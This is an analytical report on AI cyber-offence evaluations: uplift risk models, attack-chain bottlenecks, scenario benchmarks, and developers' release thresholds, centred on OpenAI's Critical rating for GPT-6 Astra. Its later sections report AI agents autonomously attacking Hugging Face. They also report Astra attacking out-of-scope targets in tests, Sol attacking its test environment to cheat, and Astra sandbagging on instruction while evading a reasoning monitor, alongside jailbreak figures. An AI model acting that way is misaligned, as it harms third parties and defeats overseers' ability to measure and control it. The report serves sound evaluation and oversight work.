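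Attackers' use of AI can also go unnoticed. In the firewall and ransomware cases, investigators recognised it from the style of the scripts and files the attackers left behind. An attacker who removed these traces might look like an unusually fast human team. Neither report names the models involved, so nobody can compare those attacks with the models' test scores.

The Hugging Face intrusion has much better records. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The intrusion is also only one case, however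 complete its records are.

To estimate how well evaluations predict real attacks, researchers would need to know the model, its safeguards, the attacker's budget, the target's defences and the outcome for a large number of real attempts, including failures. Different organisations hold different parts of this information. An AI developer can see what its users ask for but often cannot tell whether an attack worked, while a target can record a failed attempt but may not know which model the attacker used.

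Authorised penetration tests could provide a smaller but better-controlled check. For example, an evaluator could use benchmark scores to predict which of two models would get further in each of 20 companies' networks, and testers could then try both models against identical copies of each network. If the scores had no predictive value and there were no ties, the evaluator would be right 10 times on average, and 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. A good result would support using the scores to rank models, but it would not show how often a model would succeed against companies with different defences.

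## Turning test results into estimates of uplift

Public records cover too few attacks to show how often a model with a given score would succeed against a given kind of company, so estimates of uplift today have to combine test scores with expert judgement about how attacks work.

### Attack chains and bottlenecks

An attack chain describes an attack as a sequence of phases. One widely used version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases, starting with reconnaissance and ending with the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses attack chains to decide what to test.

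Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a defender can't use a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle to decide what to protect. They propose looking instead at the money, time and skill an attack requires. In their view, the main danger is that AI could make a phase of an attack easy when it used to be expensive, slow or impossible for less skilled attackers. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take specialists months.

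They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, and then put together seven representative attack chains. In each chain, they looked for bottlenecks, the phases where the attacker faces serious obstacles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. Evaluators can then concentrate on those phases, and defenders can strengthen their protections there first.

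How much time an AI model saves an attacker depends on whether it speeds up the bottleneck. Suppose a hypothetical attack takes 2 days of reconnaissance, 60 days of exploit development and 3 days of work inside the network. A model that halves the reconnaissance time saves 1 day out of 65, while one that halves the exploit development time saves 30.

The same is true of success rates. If the three steps succeed 90%, 5% and 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time. Making the first step certain to succeed raises that only to 4.5%, while doubling the middle step's success rate to 10% raises it to 8.1%. If a step succeeds with probability p, improving that step alone can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/p.

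Once AI has made the hardest part of an attack easy, something else becomes the bottleneck. The bottleneck also depends on the attacker and the target. For a spy who needs to get into one well-protected company, it may be exploit development. For the attacker in the firewall campaign, who had thousands of possible victims, it was probably labour. On a closely monitored network, the bottleneck may be staying unnoticed, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at that than GPT-5.6 Sol.

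Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges covering different phases of an attack and tried them on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 12, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded in March 2025 that it could not carry out a complete attack or significantly assist a high-impact one. That conclusion no longer describes leading models. They also criticised other evaluations for concentrating on finding and exploiting flaws and often neglecting how attackers avoid detection and keep their access, and this criticism has lasted better.

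The choice of chains also has a weakness, because Google's records cover only the attempts it noticed attackers making with the AI of the time. The chains could miss an attack that nobody had yet tried with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to keep updating the chains and to include expected future attacks.

### A risk model for ransomware

Murray and colleagues try to quantify each step from a benchmark score to yearly losses. They built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The ransomware model is the best supported, because it is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. In this scenario, criminals break into a small company through an internet-facing application, steal its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The criminals are in the middle of a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states.

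Murray and colleagues first estimated losses without AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They relied mainly on figures from the previous two or three years, before attackers widely used AI. In this baseline, any AI the attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study.

Next, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They kept a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For each factor in the risk model, they chose one of two benchmarks to indicate AI capability. They generally chose Cybench, the set of 40 CTFs that Meta also used, for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools. They chose BountyBench, which contains flaws from real systems, for exploitation.

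No data links these benchmarks to ransomware, so Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts to estimate the link, and nine took part. For each of ten factors, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated what the factor's value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and gave a second set of answers.

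Murray and colleagues limited the work by not asking about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more. The 1/p rule supports this choice because perfecting a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can raise the overall success rate by at most 18%.

Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. An expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to make each attack more successful, and mixing different experts' answers in one draw would hide that connection.

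The table shows the final multiplication with invented inputs. The last column gives each factor's share of the increase, which Murray and colleagues calculate from the logarithm of how much the factor grew.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI | Growth | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 | 21% |
| Attempts per group each year | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 | 21% |
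| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 | 47% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 | 11% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $47.5 million | × 2.4 | 100% |

The expected loss more than doubles even though no factor grows by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so if an expert overestimates all four growth rates by 20%, the estimated total is about twice what it should be.

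### How much the experts disagreed

The real estimates were very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, a minority of very high simulated results pulled the average increase in losses above the range that contained the middle half of the results. At least three-quarters of the results were therefore below the average. If eight experts expect losses to double and a ninth expects them to grow fiftyfold, the average estimate is about a sevenfold increase, which none of the nine expects.

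The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, but others did not. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline figure.

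For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They compared simulated and human estimates on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiplied, so the human estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated one.

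The simulated experts also made a logical error that the human experts mostly avoided. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that this model could also solve all the easier tasks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which attacks defenders should prioritise. That is reasonable for comparisons within the ransomware scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because most rest on estimates from simulated experts, which were often far more conservative than people's estimates.

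### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift into three kinds and express the first two as ratios:

efficacy uplift = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (the same product without AI)

In the invented ransomware example, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 1.44. Target uplift is how far AI lets attackers take on larger, richer and perhaps better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing how AI changed attacks on small and large targets.

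Uplift can look much larger as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points. When the hypothetical novice's chance of success against a defended network rose from 1% to 3%, the uplift was only 2 percentage points, but the efficacy uplift, which is the ratio of the two chances, was 3.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also traced the falls to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the average. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI made these attackers less dangerous.

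Neither efficacy nor volume was the main source of uplift in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of arrest. In Amazon's firewall case, by contrast, AI mainly helped the attacker reach more victims.

The evidence for target uplift was mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of criminals attacking small companies but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. For critical infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers towards large facilities, especially once it could solve all the benchmark tasks, but successful attacks on large facilities still grew less than those on small ones.

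Target uplift is also the hardest kind to estimate with this method. If amateurs never attack a uranium-processing plant today, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift factor still gives zero, so the method can't forecast new attempts. Murray and colleagues say that estimating the number of attempts from scratch is a separate problem.

### Scenario tests and SOLVE+

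Experts would have to guess less if the tests were more like complete attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark with this aim. Irregular takes real incidents, works out the choices and constraints the attackers faced, and builds new networks around them. The benchmark tests single tasks, sequences of steps along one route, and full campaigns with several possible routes. Testers record where a model goes wrong, such as by taking a dead-end route or losing track of what it has already done.

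The networks in Irregular's benchmark have security controls and monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. They include much that AISI's ranges leave out. But the benchmark is private, so outsiders cannot check how strong the monitoring is or whether it can end an attack. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation cannot fully reproduce real defences and human behaviour, and that the benchmark does not yet properly cover groups of cooperating agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

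Irregular also says the benchmark can be used to analyse uplift for novices, by tracking how much less a user needs to know and how much the model can do alone. These are useful clues, but they do not measure uplift without a comparison group.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a way to score the difficulty of such scenarios. Before anyone tests an AI model, the designers divide a scenario into steps and rate the human skill each step requires in five areas: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, deceiving people and operational security, which includes evading defences. They rate planning once for the whole scenario. Scores usually range from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research should be able to complete a scenario that scores below 4, while a scenario that scores from 4 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher.

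The ratings for a step combine as follows, where c is the rating in each area and n is the number of areas:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

In the scoring formula, each extra point represents about 2.7 times as much difficulty, so the hardest part of a step largely determines its score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, while a step rated 3.0 for both scores 3.7. The designers use the same formula to combine the steps into a scenario, then add one-fifth of the planning rating.

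Irregular's worked example is a ten-step imitation of operations by APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range. The whole scenario scores 5.4, of which planning contributes 0.84 and the combined steps about 4.6. A model might therefore pass a separate test of each step and still fail to complete the operation.

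The score reflects defences mainly through operational security, or staying hidden, which it treats as an additional skill that makes a step somewhat harder. In this example, defences had little effect on the two hardest steps. The score leaves out the chance that a single alert ends the attack, which can happen on a real network no matter how well the intruder did everything else.

SOLVE+ could support a rough estimate of uplift. If an agent completes a scenario that scores 5.4, a novice who can run the agent has gained an ability that would normally require an experienced researcher. But the scale describes difficulty for people, and the FrontierCyber results suggest that different things may be hard for AI models. Irregular also does not count malware development as a separate skill in SOLVE+, because it regards much of that work as ordinary programming. The score could therefore leave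 out the main obstacle for a novice who cannot program.

### Benchmarks unlike the attack

Murray and colleagues' estimates depend on experts extrapolating from benchmark tasks to attacks that may have little in common with them. For example, neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. Yet of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs had the largest estimated uplift from the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about victims. They may well have been right, but they were relying on general knowledge of AI rather than on anything the benchmarks measure.

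The choice of benchmark also seems to affect the human experts' estimates, which rose faster from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or because its selected tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

They defend the method by arguing that the alternatives also have serious gaps. Controlled trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on elite state hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials can also test only existing AI, while experts can estimate the effect of a model that solves tasks no current model can. Other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, have long used expert estimates for similar reasons. Publishing specific numbers also lets critics say exactly which ones they reject.

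These are good reasons to build such risk models, but they don't make the estimates accurate. Also, once an AI model can solve the hardest task in the benchmark, the risk model gives the same estimate for it as for any more capable successor. Progress since late 2025 has made this a practical problem, and newer risk models would need harder indicators.

### Linked steps and unknown defences

Multiplying the chances of several steps is often a mistake, because the steps may not be independent. Murray and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. If an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones, multiplying these chances gives the correct chance of completing the whole attack.

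The experts still have to estimate those conditional chances well, which is difficult without knowing how defences vary between companies. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. An attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of two steps against a weak company and a 10% chance against a strong one. Half of all attackers complete the first step. Most of them are inside weak companies, so 82% of them also complete the second, and 41% of all attacks succeed. An expert who used each step's average across all companies, which is 50%, would estimate that only 25% succeed.

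Assuming independence causes the opposite error when an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work: it overestimates the chance of success. Murray and colleagues combine such techniques with a formula that is correct only if the techniques succeed independently of each other. For the same invented companies, the formula gives a 75% chance that at least one technique works, but the true figure is 59% because both usually fail against the strong companies.

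Better data on defences would reduce both errors, but Murray and colleagues say that success rates by type of attacker and type of defender are rarely available. The risk models therefore describe a target mainly by its industry and size. Murray and colleagues considered modelling one typical network in detail, but decided this would not represent the variety of real networks and would need more estimates than experts could provide. They use wide ranges because the data are poor, and suggest that future work could draw on private incident records like Google's.

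Another simplification treats each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. An intruder who gets in but leaves evidence behind counts as fully successful at that step, even though the evidence may help defenders stop the attack later.

### Defenders who adapt

The risk models account for attackers adopting AI but not for defenders responding with new protections. Murray and colleagues say they left out defenders' responses because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also say these responses would be easy to add to the models.

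Uplift compares the same attacker and target with and without AI, so keeping defences fixed is correct when measuring uplift alone. The result can mislead as a forecast of losses, though, because companies may improve their defences in response. In the invented ransomware example, AI raised the yearly loss from $20 million to $47.5 million. If companies responded with protections that halved the chance of success, the loss would be about $24 million. Most of the increase would disappear, although AI would still help the attackers as much as before against any given set of defences.

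The view that attackers will move first has some support. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

Software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September 2026, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

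It is hard to tell why recorded attacks have not risen. Patches may be working, safeguards may be keeping the best models away from most criminals, or investigators may be missing attacks. Attackers may also be held back by steps that AI has not made easy, such as collecting and laundering ransoms. A patch protects only the companies that install it, so faster patching could widen the gap in security between well-run companies and neglected ones.

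### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with advice for real organisations but did not provide a numerical model. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on 1 December 2026, the same day as AISI's results, and says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report from the IT company KBY Technologies, describes the NCSC's reasoning and recommendations.

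The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It is most concerned about those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It does not claim that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It says that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that openly available models will probably reach comparable ability during 2027.

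Generalising from one simulated network to a proportion of British companies depends on several assumptions. One is that many companies are easier to attack than Zero Energy, which is plausible because the range had several protections that basic security standards do not require. Martin adds that AI models reached real systems during several companies' security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC's statement also assumes that an attacker can get into the network and use a model without its safeguards, whereas the agents in Zero Energy started with both advantages.

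The NCSC does not say how large the proportion is, and Zero Energy could not provide a figure. Estimating it would require the missing data on how many companies have each kind of defence, and success rates against each kind.

The statement about detection also goes beyond the test. AISI said its results did not show whether the models could avoid detection on a live network. In AISI's cloud exercise, one alerting system flagged some of the agents' activity and another flagged none, so whether an attack is detectable depends partly on which alerting system the company uses.

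According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's first priority is to remove unnecessary systems from the internet and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". The second is to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor. The third is to strengthen the rest of the network with better login security, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

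There is a good argument for this order, although it seems not to match the test, where the router error let the agents skip the outer layer of Zero Energy. The Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, so internal hardening without a response team may no longer do much to stop an attacker who has got in. That makes it more important to keep attackers out and to respond quickly when they get in.

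The NCSC also says that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are now probably out of date, which is the main message of fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. That conclusion needs only weak assumptions, because a company does not have to know its exact chance of being attacked to see that an assessment from before these models existed may be wrong.

Most of the recommendations are similarly safe to follow under uncertainty. Removing an unused system from the internet, for example, takes little effort and is useful even if the threat turns out to be smaller than the NCSC expects. Patching within hours is a harder decision because it leaves less time for testing, and a faulty patch can take a company's services offline. Whether the extra speed is worth that risk depends on how soon attackers will exploit a new flaw in that company's systems, which Zero Energy did not measure.

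## What release thresholds say about the target

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can estimate its uplift well. Many developers therefore publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with one. A threshold is the level of capability that triggers extra safeguards. Its wording determines which test results matter, because success on a test is good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold only if the test's target is about as hard to attack as the one the threshold describes.

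### The targets that OpenAI and Meta name

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and a model reaches either level by meeting one of two conditions. The wording for High comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, and the wording for Critical comes from its announcement of Astra's rating. Meta's two thresholds, Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, come from its report on Code World Model.

| Threshold | Target | What the model must be able to do |
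|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, first condition | "well-defended systems" | Develop working remote exploits for zero-days |
| OpenAI High, second condition | Companies or industrial sites | "Meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions |
| OpenAI Critical, first condition | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity without human help |
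| OpenAI Critical, second condition | "hardened targets" | Plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |
| Meta Cyber 1 | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | Take it over automatically, from start to finish |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Popular, current software that follows best security practice | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them |

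Cyber 1 is the easiest of these to check because Meta gives two examples of the protection it means, a fully patched network and a login that requires a second proof of identity. In its announcement, OpenAI does not list the protections that make a system "hardened" or say how many systems count as "many".

Only two of the six conditions involve defenders who act. OpenAI's lower level mentions stealth, which matters only if someone might notice the intrusion, and Cyber 2 describes a race between the model and the people who patch software. If defenders start patching faster, a model that had reached Cyber 2 could fall below it without changing. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't mention stealth, so a model that defenders always caught might still qualify as Critical.

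"Meaningfully assist" requires uplift but does not specify how much. The hypothetical novice at the start of this report gained 60 percentage points against an undefended network and 2 points against a defended one, and it is unclear from the wording whether the 2-point gain counts.

The same test result can also cross one company's threshold but not another's. AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports a Critical rating under OpenAI's wording. It would not clearly meet Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, because the range was small and its patches were at least two months old.

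These definitions may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first model to reach that level, and it launched the model two days later. The targets in the main tests it cited had very different defences.

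| Test | Defences on the target | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Standard protections in V8, without the rest of the browser | 100% |
| ExploitBench with newer flaws | The same, plus official Chrome releases | 39% |
| Sandbox Bench | Software like that in OpenAI's own systems, on its own | 10 of 22 challenges |
| Browser | The official release, after a first success on a weaker build | Code execution outside the sandbox |
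| Operating system | A "hardened configuration" | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Real products with varying protections | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Simulated networks with monitoring that reacts | 9 of 10 challenges at least once |

Sandbox Bench is an internal test on programs that run or read untrusted files and on proxies that control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws in these programs and proxies were zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one of the 22 challenges. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%.

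OpenAI supplied source code in most of its own tests, but not in SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7%. This result suggests that keeping source code secret will protect software less than it used to, although the benchmark does not require the model to break into anything.

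OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows the first Critical condition, about zero-days in many hardened systems, but there is little evidence for "many". OpenAI describes its own experts testing only two hardened targets, a browser and an operating system. The system card introduces them with the word "including", so there may have been others, but it does not give the total or report whether Astra failed on any. Two successes out of two would be much stronger evidence than two out of twenty. Irregular also reports that Astra found zero-days in phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

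The evidence for "without human intervention" is better. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to move from the weaker browser build to the official release but gave it no technical ideas. A person who only checks the result and sets the next goal contributes little to the exploit.

The September evidence on the second condition, about complete attacks, came mainly from CyScenarioBench, and outsiders cannot check how strong its defences are. AISI's results on Zero Energy helped to fill this gap three months later.

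### GPT-6.2 Astra and AISI's support for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was published on 17 November. According to Thesis9, it rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical. Two weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy. AISI said the result showed that the models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This description almost exactly matches OpenAI's second condition.

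The result is strong evidence for the "novel" part of the condition, because the agents were given only a goal and AISI emphasises that they found attack paths nobody had planted. It is weaker evidence for the "end-to-end" part, because the router error let the agents skip the break-in. The range was also only partly hardened, since one group of Windows protections was off and nobody responded to alerts.

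AISI's support is still valuable because OpenAI builds, tests and rates its own models, and AISI does not sell them. A Critical rating brings delays and restrictions, but it also draws attention to how powerful a model is, so OpenAI's interests could bias its judgement either way.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the High level is released, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored the model whenever it used tools inside the company, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Some of the delay arose because OpenAI had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

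The main change for the public was in which tasks Astra would do. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch version would review code and help with patches but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Approved defenders could get a less restricted version through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI measured how often the model completed different kinds of request with each type of access.

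| Type of request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same Critical rating. What an attacker could gain from Astra depends on which kind of access they have and how easily they could get around the refusals.

OpenAI tested refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters in the released product. Four outside companies tested the model and its filters together and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. It added protections against them, but a determined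 attacker may find more.

OpenAI also considered three possible disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. For each, it assessed uplift, meaning whether Astra reduced the skill, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. The published system card gives no estimates of this uplift, and OpenAI keeps its fuller safeguards report private because attackers could use some of the details.

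### Whether capability is a good enough proxy

OpenAI treats capability as a proxy for risk, at least when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. There are strong practical reasons to do this. Uplift trials are slow, as RAND's showed, and a trial against well-defended targets would need many more people. While waiting for the results, a developer would have to either release the model without extra safeguards or withhold it from defenders who could use it to find and fix flaws.

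A developer can also act sensibly without being sure. Let p be the probability that a model really is dangerous enough to need the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

p × (cost of leaving them out when the model needs them) > (1 − p) × (cost of adding them when it doesn't)

If the first cost is 20 times the second, the developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a Critical capability would then be enough reason to start adding them. But the ratio may be smaller, because strict safeguards also hinder defenders. At a ratio of 3 to 1, p would have to be above 25%.

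Uplift compares an attacker with and without AI, so it can't measure the risk that a model will attack someone on its own initiative, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, where there was no human attacker. That risk depends on what the model can do and how likely it is to try. OpenAI gave its models very hard ExploitGym tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Gooding describes a less reassuring AISI test, in which Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when it hadn't been told whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when its instructions prohibited internet access. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, so it might behave differently on a real network.

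The case for using capability as a proxy is weaker when the test uses a different target from the one the threshold describes. Success on an undefended network does not show that a model could defeat a hardened one. Failure on an undefended network is more informative, as it was in Meta's tests of Code World Model. Tests on easy targets can therefore often show that a model is below a threshold, but rarely that it is above one.

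Even a failed test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model was trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly deliberately and hide it. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI found no proof that Astra does this without instructions, but says it probably could not catch it reliably. A low score from a model like Astra is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

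### Whether a vague threshold can be checked

Critics of current frameworks argue that outsiders cannot hold a company to a threshold if they cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

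The scores depend heavily on the researchers' idea of a good framework, which comes from an earlier proposal that three of them helped write. They also measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. The finding about vague wording is more reliable because readers can check it against the frameworks. OpenAI's wording is vague in the same way, since it doesn't define "hardened" or "many".

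A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had ignored a threshold that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

Their preferred solution pairs two measurable thresholds. If a model reaches one on a risk indicator, its safeguards must reach the other on a control indicator. For example, a company might promise that if a model takes over a fully patched network with an active defender in at least 2 of 10 runs, it will not release the model until safeguards stop 99% of expert attempts to get the model's help with such an attack.

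This solution also uses capability as a proxy for risk, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Capability can be the risk indicator as long as the company specifies the target and the score. Choosing the numbers is harder. Stelling and colleagues want risk models to justify them, but experts' estimates in the ransomware model differed widely. A company could set a precise, easily checked threshold that was still much too high, but outsiders could then dispute the number and see when the company ignored or raised it.

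A fixed target would also go out of date as defences and attackers improve. The company would have to update it and publish each change, along with results for the same model on the old and new versions. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a model had become safer or the test had become harder.

### What an outsider would need to know

OpenAI disclosed a lot about Astra's tests, but not enough for an outsider to check the rating independently.

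| What a report should disclose | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra's rating |
|---|---|
| Which condition the model met, and which tests showed it | Both conditions and all the tests, but not which test supported which condition |
| Every target, including those the model failed to break into | One browser and one operating system, with no total |
| Which protections were on | A general description, such as "official stable release" |
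| Starting access and information | Source code, standard research tools and web access |
| Monitoring and response | Nothing about the browser and operating system tests |
| Time, attempts, cost and human help | Hours, number of helper agents and limits on human help, but not the number of attempts |
| Which safeguards were on | Different descriptions in different places |

The last row matters for comparing Astra with another model, because OpenAI's announcements leave the test conditions unclear. OpenAI says in its 1 September announcement that its benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access, and in its launch announcement that it ran ExploitBench without production safeguards. Both statements might describe the same runs, but the reader has to guess.

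The contents of the GPT-6.2 card suggest one improvement, with separate sections for the tests that informed the Critical assessment and for additional tests. This makes it easier to see which results the company relied on.

OpenAI has a good reason not to name the products or describe their exact configurations, since doing so could help attackers while the flaws remain unpatched. But it could give the number of targets and attempts without revealing those details, and it could publish the list of protections once the vendors have fixed the flaws. Until then, an institute such as AISI could examine the confidential records and report whether they support the rating.

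AISI's account of Zero Energy is a good model for other accounts because it lists the range's faults and missing defences, so readers can decide whether it was "hardened" in the sense they care about.
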